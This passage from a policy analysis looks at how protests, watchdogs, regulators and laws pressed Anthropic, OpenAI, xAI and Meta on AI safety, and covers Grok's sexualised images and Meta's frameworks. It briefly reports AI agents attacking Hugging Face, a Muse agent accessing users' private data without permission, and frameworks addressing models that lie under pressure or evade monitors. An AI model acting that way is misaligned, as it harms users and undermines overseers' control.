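*Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* (2026) reproduces a post in which Trazzi linked the March protest to Anthropic's decision a month earlier to drop the promise to pause from its scaling policy. That decision also shows a weakness in the campaign, because a chief executive who makes a conditional promise can drop it before the condition is met, as Anthropic dropped a stronger one.

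The July march had the same demand. Under the pause the organisers wanted, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices*, companies could keep offering their existing models but would stop training larger and more capable ones, and their researchers would move to narrower uses of AI and to safety. The article puts the crowd at over 200, Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) puts it at about 400, and Hunter's *Photos* (2026), a report for the local news site Mission Local, puts it in the hundreds.

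Many of the marchers had come for other reasons, including rents, lost jobs and the environment. Trazzi had expected 13 groups, and he quoted the writer Scott Alexander's estimate that about half the participants came from the AI safety movement and half from groups such as opponents of data centres. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI Global, told the London crowd that their different concerns all led to the conclusion "slow down". A broad coalition brings more people, but a company that agreed to the conditional promise could not expect all of them to stop protesting. The cage-free campaigners avoided this problem by agreeing on one demand.

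By September the organisers had turned to government. Trazzi explained that Amodei and Altman had both called for the state to help slow the industry and that Washington had not responded, so he would ask the mayor and the Board of Supervisors to enforce a pause in San Francisco. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people at the weekday march. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reported "dozens". A pause in one city would have bound Anthropic and OpenAI but not DeepMind's London laboratory or any Chinese developer, which is the outcome the conditional promise was meant to prevent. The October protest, which KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) covered, avoided this problem by appealing to Congress.

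### Whether any chief executive has accepted

Demis Hassabis has come closest to supporting a collective pause. When a Bloomberg journalist asked him about one in January 2026, he answered "I think so". Stop The AI Race says he added that international coordination was one of the main obstacles. The group announced that "Demis has taken the first step" and that it was now Musk, Altman and Amodei's turn.

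Trazzi does not treat remarks like this as acceptance. Before the July march, he distinguished what chief executives say they expect from what they commit to, and said the campaign needed commitments. On its page for that second march, the group repeated its question to Hassabis.

According to Stop The AI Race, Amodei said at Davos that he would meet Hassabis "right now" and agree to pause if coordination were possible. He left the coordinating to others, however, and by the end of November he was rejecting a full pause. The closest thing to a written acceptance of a pause is the clause in Anthropic's scaling policy on matching competitors' safeguards, but even that would not require the company to stop if its rivals did.

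Altman has promised less. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, he said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was blunter in September, writing that no lab had solved safety well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". In these statements, neither man said what OpenAI would do if its rivals stopped.

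There is little evidence for Stop The AI Race's claim that Hassabis's answer proves "public pressure works". He gave the answer four months after the London hunger strike, and to a journalist rather than to the protesters. Amodei made his similar remark at Davos before Stop The AI Race had put the conditional question to him. In July, Financial Express reported that the companies had still not responded directly to the group. The Hugging Face attack better explains OpenAI's change of tone, since Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause its own training.

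### The case for pressing the leaders

PauseAI argues that campaigners should hold companies to their safety commitments while the risks are low. If they don't, it asks, how will anyone hold companies to account when the risks are much greater? In *Protesters accuse Google of breaking its promises on AI safety*, the group also warns that letting Google off would show every other lab that safety promises don't matter. This is the leader-first argument applied to bad practices, which would spread from a leading company to the rest.

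But safety reporting had begun to slip before Google's lapse. TIME notes that OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025, a month before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, and published the tool's safety report 22 days later, the same delay as for Google's first model card. Meta's model card for Llama 4 was similarly brief. At most, Google's lapse made an existing habit look more acceptable.

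A supporter of the letter gave a different reason for choosing Google, arguing that few people knew it had fallen short on safety. Meta and xAI already had bad safety reputations, so another complaint about them would have taught the public little. Researchers have similarly found that boycotts tend to target companies with good reputations to damage.

Leaders who already accept that AI is dangerous are also easier to argue with. Speaking outside DeepMind, Sheremet pointed out that Hassabis had signed the public statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The campaigners could therefore ask why his company's conduct did not match the statement, without first having to persuade him that the danger was real.

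Many staff also agree with the protesters. In late July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, calls many of them "terrified", but stresses that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) describes the letter's central idea as a slowdown that outsiders can verify and that binds every company at once. The conditional promise lacks both features. The letter drew several times as many people as any of the marches, and some of the chief executives signed it. One critic, the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky, replied that "they could just stop" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*).

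Stop The AI Race tried to use this sympathy in September by inviting employees to join the march, and protesters also called on them to resign. These requests conflict, because an employee who resigns can no longer argue for the conditional promise from inside the company. The companies whose staff are most likely to listen would also lose their most cautious people first.

### The case against

The critic of the parliamentarians' letter also objected that it picked the wrong company, since Google was at worst the third best developer at publishing safety tests and Meta and xAI were "far worse". When the letter appeared, xAI had not published any safety report for Grok 4, released in July. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group was concerned about other companies as well and had focused on Google because it was close by. Campaigners with few resources and a British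 membership can reach DeepMind's office and British parliamentarians, but would struggle to put the same pressure on xAI. This is a practical reason to start with Google, but it does not show that pressure would do the most good there.

Anthropic argues against pausing alone because the least careful developers would then set the pace. That argument also counts against pressing Anthropic to stop. Trazzi accepts much of this. "The problem is they can't stop the race, unless other people stop," he told the July marchers. The conditional demand avoids weakening the leading developer, but only because it requires nothing of that developer until those behind it have agreed.

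Some critics dispute that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals. One has collected accounts from people, including the early investor Dustin Moskovitz, who understood Amodei to have promised that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic later released models that did. Its employees have replied that the company never explicitly made this commitment. A private assurance is much harder to enforce than the text Google signed in Seoul, which is one reason PauseAI's first big campaign against a leading developer was about whether Google had kept its written commitments.

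Companies may also conclude that conceding invites more pressure, a risk Baron and Diermeier describe when activists don't spare the companies that concede first. PauseAI's supporters marched past Google DeepMind in late February, a month or so after Hassabis gave his answer, and PauseAI (2026) cited that answer as a reason to think a pause was possible. Stop The AI Race left DeepMind off its route in March, when it was asking the other companies to follow Hassabis, but returned to DeepMind in July. Hassabis could reasonably have concluded that saying "I think so" had spared DeepMind only one march.

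### Whether a campaign can cost enough

A former corporate campaigner at The Humane League, who left to explore similar work on AI, has a more basic doubt. In the campaigner's experience, a food company gives way when fighting the campaign would cost at least as much as conceding. Switching to cage-free eggs adds a known and limited cost, so a moderately sized campaign could cost a company more than the switch. Falling slightly behind in AI might cost a developer almost any amount. The campaigner cited Google, which had more than 90% of the search market but still went into emergency mode when Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. If AI is worth as much as the companies believe, a campaign would have to threaten enormous losses to win meaningful safeguards.

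Another participant in the exchange replied that if a small delay is so costly to an AI company, a campaign that causes small delays is a powerful threat. The campaigner agreed and became much less certain of the original point. The size of that threat is still unknown, because the recent protests have not come close to delaying any company. They have been peaceful marches of a few hundred people at most, held months apart. Home Depot held out against Rainforest Action Network through hundreds of demonstrations, even though its concession was far cheaper. The campaigner had already noticed that AI groups made radical demands but used milder tactics than many Humane League campaigns.

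The calculation also depends on the demand. A small campaign could win the conditional promise because it requires almost nothing of a company, but for the same reason the promise changes nothing until the most reluctant company makes it too. PauseAI's three reporting demands would require slightly more, perhaps delaying a release by a few weeks, and would take effect at once. The former campaigner warned that companies like vague commitments, and wished for a trusted body to certify safety tests so that campaigners could demand something exact. PauseAI's demands were precise enough that Google could not claim to have met them by saying that it took safety seriously, and its reply about the outside testers was the most specific answer that any company gave in these campaigns.

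## Outside pressure on xAI

xAI's office was on the route of the San Francisco march in March 2026, but the organisers left it out in July and September. Most of the pressure on Elon Musk's company has come from watchdog groups that track its promises, from researchers at rival developers, and from regulators. The regulators got changes within days. The others waited weeks or months for a document that xAI had already promised to governments.

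### The overdue framework

xAI had promised at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework by February 2025. The draft it released that month consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher was writing for The Midas Project, a watchdog group that records when AI companies change or break their safety policies. On 19 February 2025, about a week after the Paris summit, The Midas Project (2025) announced a tracker of the Seoul promises and named xAI, Meta and Mistral among the companies that had not fully kept theirs.

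xAI had given itself until 10 May to finish the framework. It missed that date too, and The Midas Project again pointed it out, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported four days later.

In July xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, the safety report that leading developers usually publish with a new model. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who called the omission "reckless" and a break with other major developers' practice. Marks wanted to know which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards.

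Dan Hendrycks, who was advising xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. xAI did not answer Nolan's questions. Hendrycks also directs the Center for AI Safety, which joined the campaign against Anthropic in November 2026, so at least one organisation pressing Anthropic, the leader, has also been able to talk privately with xAI, the laggard.

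In its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), published the same month, the Future of Life Institute asked xAI to put its test results in future model cards, bring its draft framework up to the level of Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and publish a whistleblowing policy.

On 20 August, xAI (2025) replaced the draft with a finished Risk Management Framework, about five weeks after Marks's criticism, a little over three months after the missed deadline and six months after the tracker. All of these may have helped. The European Union's code of practice may have helped too, because xAI had signed its safety chapter, which commits signatories to having a framework.

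The framework's content is better evidence of what prompted it than its timing is. Marks had asked for test results, and xAI wrote only that it "may publish" some and might redact them. The watchdogs had asked for the framework that xAI had promised under the Seoul commitments, and xAI published one. xAI was therefore probably fulfilling an overdue promise under pressure from the watchdogs, more than responding to Marks, a researcher at a rival company.

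### A limit broken within a week

The August framework was more specific than some of its rivals because it set two numerical limits. The first covered biological and chemical weapons. xAI listed five steps toward such a weapon, including planning and getting round supply controls, and worked with SecureBio to write test questions about restricted information. It would release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 of these questions.

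The other limit used MASK, a test that compares a model's answers when asked neutrally with its answers under pressure to lie. xAI would release a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time.

Both limits were loose. If a model answered 1 in 20 restricted questions at random, someone who asked 20 different ones would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. xAI also filters conversations about these topics, so the real chance might be lower. But outsiders could check the limits, which they couldn't do with many other frameworks.

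The Midas Project checked whether xAI was following its framework and found that, a week after publishing it, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that had been dishonest 71.9% of the time on MASK. xAI said the framework's limit on dishonesty did not apply because it had built the model for coding. Gallagher answers that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with a model that acts on its own, as coding agents do. xAI's explanation is also weak because the framework ties the limit to "system deployment" and makes no exception for coding models.

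The next model Gallagher discusses, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. xAI may have trained it to meet the limit, or it may have met the limit without such training. Outsiders at least knew these two models' scores, whereas in July nobody outside xAI knew how Grok 4 had performed on its safety tests.

xAI (2025) issued a new version on 30 December and stated that it complied with California's SB 53, which took effect two days later. The version that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June 2026 borrows its terms from the European code. It adds manipulation to the list of risks, names government hackers among the attackers that its security must consider, and promises a full risk assessment at least once a year. The August 2025 version had claimed only to protect against thieves who did not work for a government.

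Neither numerical limit appears in the June version. xAI now promises to release a model only if it judges the risks "acceptable", and publishes no figure that others could check. SB 53 may have contributed to the change. While the framework was voluntary, exceeding the MASK limit caused xAI some embarrassment. Under the law, it could bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for xAI, but a company can avoid the penalty by promising nothing measurable.

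The Future of Life Institute complained in its summer 2026 index, based on evidence gathered up to 3 June, that nothing in xAI's procedures connected a breach of its thresholds to a decision about release. The June framework makes that connection on paper, but with the numbers removed, it is hard to tell whether xAI ever uses it.

### Sexualised images and the regulators

Just before Christmas 2025, xAI added an image-editing button to Grok, according to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*, a Romanian version of an AFP report. People on X, Musk's social network, used it to digitally undress real women and children in photographs. The nonprofit AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January and found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit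 image generation on Grok*. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

In its August framework, xAI had presented Grok's openness on X as a safeguard because staff could watch how the public used it and respond quickly. The images spread in public for more than two weeks before xAI restricted the button.

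Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, moved faster. It contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users (Ofcom, 2026). X replied in time. On 9 January, Grok's image editing became available only to paying subscribers (CalMatters, 2026), which made the abuse less common but did not forbid it.

Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the worst cases can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site. On 15 January, X told Ofcom that it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people.

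California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened his own investigation the same week. On 16 January he ordered xAI to stop making and distributing the images (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). In the letter he acknowledged the steps xAI had taken in the previous few days, according to The Mendocino Voice's *California orders Elon Musk’s AI company to immediately stop sharing sexual deepfakes* (2026). The European Commission began its investigation on 26 January (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). That was too late to have prompted either of xAI's restrictions, and California's investigation began too late to have prompted the first.

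Ofcom's pressure is the most likely cause of both, though not necessarily the only one. Newspapers were covering the images heavily, and xAI could have expected other regulators to step in. But press coverage alone gave xAI no particular reason to act on the day of Ofcom's deadline. Musk was publicly accusing the British of looking for "any excuse" to censor shortly before his companies acted, so his statements were a poor guide to what they would do.

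Even after the restrictions, Reuters found Grok still producing sexualised images when users said that the person had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In February, Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate illegal images made with the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act mostly leaves out chatbots that neither search the internet nor let users share what they make. Grok could still produce sexualised images either because xAI's fix worked badly or because X's promise to Ofcom covered only the Grok account on X.

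Ofcom had more success with a related fault. It told X that accounts with no proof of age could sometimes see pornography on the platform, and X "implemented immediate changes", according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). In October Ofcom dropped that part of the case without making a finding. X has also agreed to review suspected illegal hate and terrorism posts within 24 hours on average and to report its performance every quarter for a year, according to The Next Web's *Musk’s X commits to UK regulator on hate speech*. It met its review-time targets in its first report. In July the European Commission approved X's plan for correcting earlier breaches of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

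The Digital Services Act already required X to assess the risks of its services every year. Vergnolle found that X's three reports never assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". So this legal duty, which X could interpret for itself, did little, but an official with the power to fine got a response in four days by sending a letter with a deadline.

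Regulators may lose some of that influence by taking so long. By early December 2026, almost eleven months after Ofcom opened its case, neither Ofcom nor the European Commission had announced a decision on the Grok images. If neither imposes a penalty, Musk's companies will have less reason to respond quickly next time.

An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect on 2 December. Governments and the European Parliament had added it to the EU's AI law in response to the Grok scandal. The ban also covers apps that contain such a system, so X and xAI cannot avoid it by moving the feature from one service to another.

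### How long each kind of pressure took

| Pressure | Kind | Change that followed | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker of Seoul promises, 19 February 2025 | Campaign group | Finished framework, 20 August 2025 | Six months |
| Missed deadline publicised, May 2025 | Campaign group | The same framework | Just over three months |
| Marks's criticism of Grok 4, by 17 July 2025 | Rival's researcher | The same framework, with no firm promise to publish test results | About five weeks |
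| SB 53 enacted, late September 2025 | Law | Framework citing SB 53, 30 December 2025 | Three months, but two days before the law took effect |
| Ofcom's first contact, 5 January 2026 | Regulator | Image editing for subscribers only, 9 January | Four days |
| Ofcom's formal investigation, 12 January 2026 | Regulator | Measures against intimate images, by 15 January | Three days |
| Ofcom's concerns about age checks, 2026 | Regulator | Consistent blocking of pornography | "Immediate", according to Ofcom |

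The comparison is a little unfair to the campaigners, because a company can switch off a feature in a day but needs longer to write a framework. Stopping abusive images had far more public support than getting a report on a model's dangerous capabilities. The regulators also relied on evidence from outside groups such as AI Forensics. Still, xAI met its legal deadline for a framework with two days to spare, after missing both the deadline it had promised governments and the one it had set for itself.

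The pressure that worked fastest addressed a narrow kind of harm. No regulator used the Grok scandal to make xAI test more thoroughly whether its models could help with biological weapons or escape control. SB 53 and the European code cover those dangers, but so far they have produced only documents.

### What makes xAI hard to press

xAI does what Musk wants, so campaigners have no independent board or chief executive to persuade if he refuses. Musk also owns the social network where much of the argument about his companies takes place.

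Bad publicity may even help Musk's companies. xAI advertised a "spicy" mode for making videos, and some people presumably choose Grok because it refuses less. Vergnolle argues that the company deliberately removed Grok's guardrails, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She cites a report in *Le Monde* that French prosecutors suspect, but have not established, that Musk encouraged the deepfake controversy to raise X's value. If they are even partly right, xAI can benefit from the kind of scandal activists threaten it with. In Baron and Diermeier's terms, it is hard for activists to inflict harm on xAI by criticising it.

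xAI's place inside SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, protects it further. An AI developer that depends on its own sales can lose a great deal if customers leave over safety. SpaceX would still have its launch and satellite businesses, and few people who buy those services will choose a supplier by the quality of its AI safety reports.

xAI also seems to have few employees who would side with campaigners. Its safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, although Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a "meaningful safety team" at the company. A campaign that relied on sympathetic staff would have few people to work with, and xAI would have less reason to fear losing them. xAI did not answer the institute's 2026 survey and has not visibly responded to its failing grade.

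### Where xAI may be softer

Musk has called AI an existential threat since 2014, and he has sometimes acted on that view. In August 2024 he endorsed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on xAI as well as its rivals. Google and Meta opposed it, and Anthropic said only that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill, so xAI never had to comply with it, but Musk could not have counted on a veto when he endorsed it.

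In September 2026 he was also the first rival chief executive to back Amodei's call to pace frontier AI development, and he signed the White House accord later that month.

All of these steps would apply to xAI's competitors too. Musk has been more willing to support industry-wide rules than to have xAI voluntarily match Anthropic's practices. His hostility to Ofcom is consistent with this, since he treats rules about what people post as censorship but rules about dangerous models as common sense. Campaigners might therefore find it easier to win his support for a law on frontier models than to get xAI to improve its practices alone.

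xAI has two further points of exposure, neither of which campaigners have tested much. Anthropic, as a large customer for SpaceXAI's computing capacity, could ask for safety conditions when the two companies renegotiate. But Anthropic needs the computing, and may now be less willing to let its staff call its supplier reckless.

SpaceX's investors are the other possible source of pressure. They invested in rockets and satellites as well as an AI developer, and many may have no view on frontier safety frameworks. They are more likely to object to fines, a blocked website or a court case over images of children, because those threaten the value of the whole group. None of the changes at xAI so far followed pressure from investors, who could complain but could not outvote Musk because he controls the company.

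## Outside pressure on Meta

Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so its investors have little more power over him than SpaceX's investors have over Musk. Yet Meta has responded to pressure more than xAI has. It published a safety framework on time, replaced it with a fuller one, widened its bug bounty to cover catastrophic risks, and was the only returning company whose score rose in the summer 2026 AI Safety Index. But it refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and Zuckerberg rejected the industry-wide slowdown that other chief executives wanted.

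| Date | What Meta did | Pressure beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February 2025 | Published its first safety framework | Promise at the Seoul summit, nine months earlier |
| July 2025 | Refused to sign the EU code | EU published the code about a week earlier |
| August 2025 | Restricted what its chatbots say to teenagers | Questions from Reuters earlier that month, then senators and attorneys general |
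| April 2026 | Published a fuller framework | SB 53, in force for three months; European enforcement due in August |
| April 2026 | Kept its new model closed | Criticism of open release, for about three years |
| Mid-2026 | Held back its Muse agent | Lawsuits over children's safety, for several years |
| 15 September 2026 | Rejected an industry-wide slowdown | Staff letter in late July; Amodei's call three days earlier |

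### A promise kept on time

Meta (2025) published its first framework a week before the Paris summit and described it as "in line with" the commitments it had signed in Seoul in May 2024. This is further evidence that those commitments prompted the framework more than Anthropic's example did.

The framework required little of Meta at the time. The company committed to stop developing a model only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and Meta could not reduce the risk. It also said it planned to keep releasing models openly, the practice its critics objected to most. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had written to Zuckerberg about this in June 2023, after the first Llama model leaked online. A month later, Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download.

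### The code Meta refused and the wording it borrowed

In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, who runs Meta's public policy, said the company would not sign the European code because it created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the AI Act required. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and xAI accepted the safety chapter. Meta was therefore willing to reject a code that all its main American rivals accepted at least in part.

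Nine months later, on 7 April 2026, Meta replaced its framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which borrows from the code. Companies that sign the code must reassess their frameworks every twelve months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think that a framework's adequacy, or their adherence to it, has been materially undermined. Meta makes the same promise in nearly the same words. The AI Act binds Meta whether or not it signs the code, so its lawyers had good reason to use language that European regulators would recognise.

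Other passages follow California's SB 53. Meta now treats a model as "frontier" if its training, including later fine-tuning, took at least 10^26 computing operations, which is close to the law's definition. It is developing a way for staff to report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", a phrase from the law. It also promises to give the authorities summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, as the law requires. The Future of Life Institute suspected that legal deadlines had prompted several companies' revisions, and the wording of Meta's revision supports that suspicion.

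Meta took other ideas from its rivals. It promised to publish a "model spec", a description of how it intends its models to behave, two years after OpenAI published a document with that name. Meta also set a limit on a test it calls Agent Misalignment, which is probably based on experiments that Anthropic published in 2025 under a very similar name. To decide whether a danger is new, Meta now compares what its model makes possible with what people could do without general-purpose AI, much as Google DeepMind already did. The law probably explains why Meta revised its framework when it did, and its rivals' practices help explain what it wrote.

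New staff are another likely cause of Meta's new framework. In 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a data company, mainly to hire its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) write in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* that Meta also wanted the best people from Scale's Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Labs. Scale's researchers had helped write MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. xAI once based a limit on it, and Meta's new framework uses it too. Outside campaigners may deserve little credit for the framework, since Meta's new safety staff would have wanted to write one anyway.

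Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's AI Safety Index was "already having an impact in internal discussions", but he did not say at which companies. He has an interest in believing this because the index is his institute's work.

### Softer labels and a wider trigger

The institute's reviewers counted Meta among the companies that had weakened promises to pause. According to the change log in the new framework, "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations" at the critical level of risk, and "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations" at the high level.

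These labels overstate the practical difference. The 2025 version already let Meta resume development once it had identified adequate safeguards. The 2026 version also requires Meta to put those safeguards in place and show that they reduce the risk to a moderate level. The critical level is also easier to reach, because a model no longer has to be unique. It now qualifies if continuing to develop it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe.

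Whether the framework binds Meta depends on who decides that a model is safe enough to release. The chief AI officer, Wang, is responsible for building the models, approves their release and supervises the director of alignment and risk. Meta does not promise an independent audit of how it applies the framework, and the institute has asked it to establish one.

Meta published some figures that outsiders can use, although it calls them illustrative and subject to revision. On BioTIER, a test of information that could help someone make biological weapons, a model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time. The requirement falls to 40% when people use known tricks to get around the model's safeguards. On MASK, which tests whether a model lies under pressure, it must score at least 40%, which apparently allows it to lie more often than xAI's old limit did. These requirements are low,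 but xAI removed its own figures two months later.

Meta has also been slow to publish the safety reports it promised. It released its Muse Spark model on 8 April 2026 and described a report on the model's risks the same day in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Kai Williams wrote on 20 April, in *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break* (2026), that the 158-page report had come out the previous week. The report was still a great improvement on the brief model card for Llama 4.

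When Meta released a more capable model, Muse Wonder, on 12 October, it again promised a full report "soon", according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026). The missing details mattered more this time. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reports that Meta could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, posed a high risk of chemical and biological misuse. Meta said its safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower, but customers could use the model before outsiders could read the full evidence. The framework requires a report only "in a timely manner", so Meta may not have broken its rule.

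### From open models to paid access

Muse Spark was Meta's first AI model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. This gave critics of open release much of what they wanted. Meta can monitor how people use a closed model, filter its answers and switch it off, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

Money explains Meta's shift away from open models better than outside pressure does. Meta kept releasing open models through three years of criticism, then changed course after spending heavily on data centres and researchers. The Decoder suggests that this spending now has to start paying for itself. Meta charges up to $200 a month for Muse Wonder. It also hasn't renounced open models. Wang said in April that Meta planned to open-source future versions, and the new framework still has rules for open releases.

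A company that sells access to its models has more customers who can complain about them. The Irish Times' *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta has reached AI ‘frontier’* (2026) reports that Meta will sell the best versions of Muse Wonder directly to businesses, competing with Anthropic and OpenAI. These customers can compare safety reports and choose another supplier, which people who used Llama for free had less reason to do.

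They may also need convincing that Meta's reports are accurate. After the Llama 4 release in 2025, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, admitted that the company had "fudged" the test results "a little bit". Williams quotes Mowshowitz as saying that Meta's statements about its models' abilities were "not to be trusted". A detailed safety report could help repair Meta's reputation, which gives the company a commercial reason to publish more.

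### The agent Zuckerberg held back

On 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei called for a slower pace, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had delayed Muse "for several months to focus on safety and security". He also said that Meta had not asked anyone else to wait, and had acted because it was "clearly the right thing for people and for us" (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*).

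The delayed product was probably the Muse agent, an app that runs errands for its user, although some reports described Muse as a model. Asianet Newsable's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg Admits AI Moved Faster Than Metaverse Vision* quotes an interview in which Zuckerberg said that Meta had had a "quite good" version a few months earlier and wanted to get the privacy and security right. The agent connects to Gmail, calendars, PayPal and Apple Health, so a mistake could expose the user's private information or spend their money. Holding back such a product is very different from pausing the training of a more powerful model.

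Rivals' conduct probably did not cause the delay. Meta launched the agent in early September, so a delay of several months most likely began before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Amodei's call came after the launch, but it seems to have prompted Zuckerberg to talk about the delay, which he used as evidence that companies can slow down without an agreement.

The states' lawsuits over children's safety may have made Meta more careful, but Zuckerberg did not cite them as a reason, and there is no independent account of the decision to delay. Even after the delay, some users have accused Muse of viewing or sharing private information without permission, according to *Meta 发布 Muse Wonder 模型，扎克伯格称公司已在 AI 前沿领域追上竞争对手*, the Chinese technology site IT之家's summary of a Financial Times interview with Zuckerberg.

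### Why Zuckerberg rejects a slowdown

Zuckerberg argues that companies already have enough reason to be careful. Customers will not want agents that disobey them, and a company whose products cause harm can face lawsuits. Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom* quotes his prediction that "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind". This resembles Amodei's race to the top, except that the pressure comes from customers and no company has to set an example.

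The argument is convincing for an agent that empties its user's bank account, but much weaker for harm to other people. An agent that helps its user make a weapon has done what the customer asked, and the prospect of a lawsuit may not deter a company much if the harm is too large for any company to pay for.

Zuckerberg also objects on principle. His August 2026 essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, describes a balance of power as the foundation of safety and calls it "inherently problematic" to think that the only safe path is an extreme concentration of power. Two months later, according to Búsqueda's *Zuckerberg afirma que Meta ya alcanzó “frontera” de IA*, he said companies could build AI responsibly with normal safeguards and rejected the idea that it would simply act on its own. Yet Meta's framework lists AI that evades or disables its monitors as a possible route to catastrophe. The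 views of safety staff and the demands of regulators probably explain that part of the framework better than Zuckerberg's beliefs do.

The letter that 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed in July did not change his position, nor did Altman's and Musk's support for Amodei's call. Some of Meta's leaders sound more worried than he does. Wang wrote on X that "superintelligence is arriving" and that what people did over the next year would have great consequences, according to Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*. Wang also raised concerns about AI that improves itself, but the article reports no promise by Meta to do anything differently.

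Zuckerberg is more willing to accept rules that he has helped to write. Búsqueda reports that he played a key part in drafting the White House accord. He also supports independent evaluators, calling them "industry best practice", and says that Meta already uses them in several areas. For campaigners who want Meta to accept the terms Anthropic gave METR, the accord is not much of a concession, because Meta helped to write its loose requirements.

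### What worked on Facebook and Instagram

Meta has faced pressure over social media for much longer than over AI. Advertising brings in nearly all its revenue, but millions of small businesses advertise on its platforms, so even famous brands account for only a small share of its income. In July 2020 more than 1,000 companies stopped advertising on Facebook to protest hate speech. Zuckerberg reportedly told staff that the advertisers would be back "soon enough". Facebook made some changes to its rules, but its revenue the following quarter was 22% higher than a year earlier.

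Leaked documents influenced Facebook more than a request from attorneys general did. In May 2021, 44 attorneys general asked Facebook to abandon its plan for a version of Instagram for children, but the company kept working on it. In September the *Wall Street Journal* published leaked internal research on the harm Instagram did to some teenage girls. Facebook paused the project two weeks later, days before a Senate hearing.

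In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, before the article appeared. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry the day after it was published, and 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies later that month. By the end of August, Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and to avoid discussing suicide, self-harm and eating disorders with them.

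In both cases, the harm was to children and reporters had Meta's own documents, so Meta could not easily claim that outsiders had misunderstood its products. Safety campaigners would gain a lot from similar documents, such as an internal test showing that a model could help make a weapon, but staff have reason to fear providing them. The institute gives Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable marks but says Meta undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent.

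Lawsuits have cost Meta far more money, but they take years. Dozens of states sued in October 2023 over its platforms' effects on young people. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle with a number of states, one of the largest settlements in American corporate history. Even the full amount is only about 1% of Meta's $1.8 trillion market value. Its shares also rose almost 10% in the weeks after it launched the Muse agent.

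### Threats that might reach Meta's AI business

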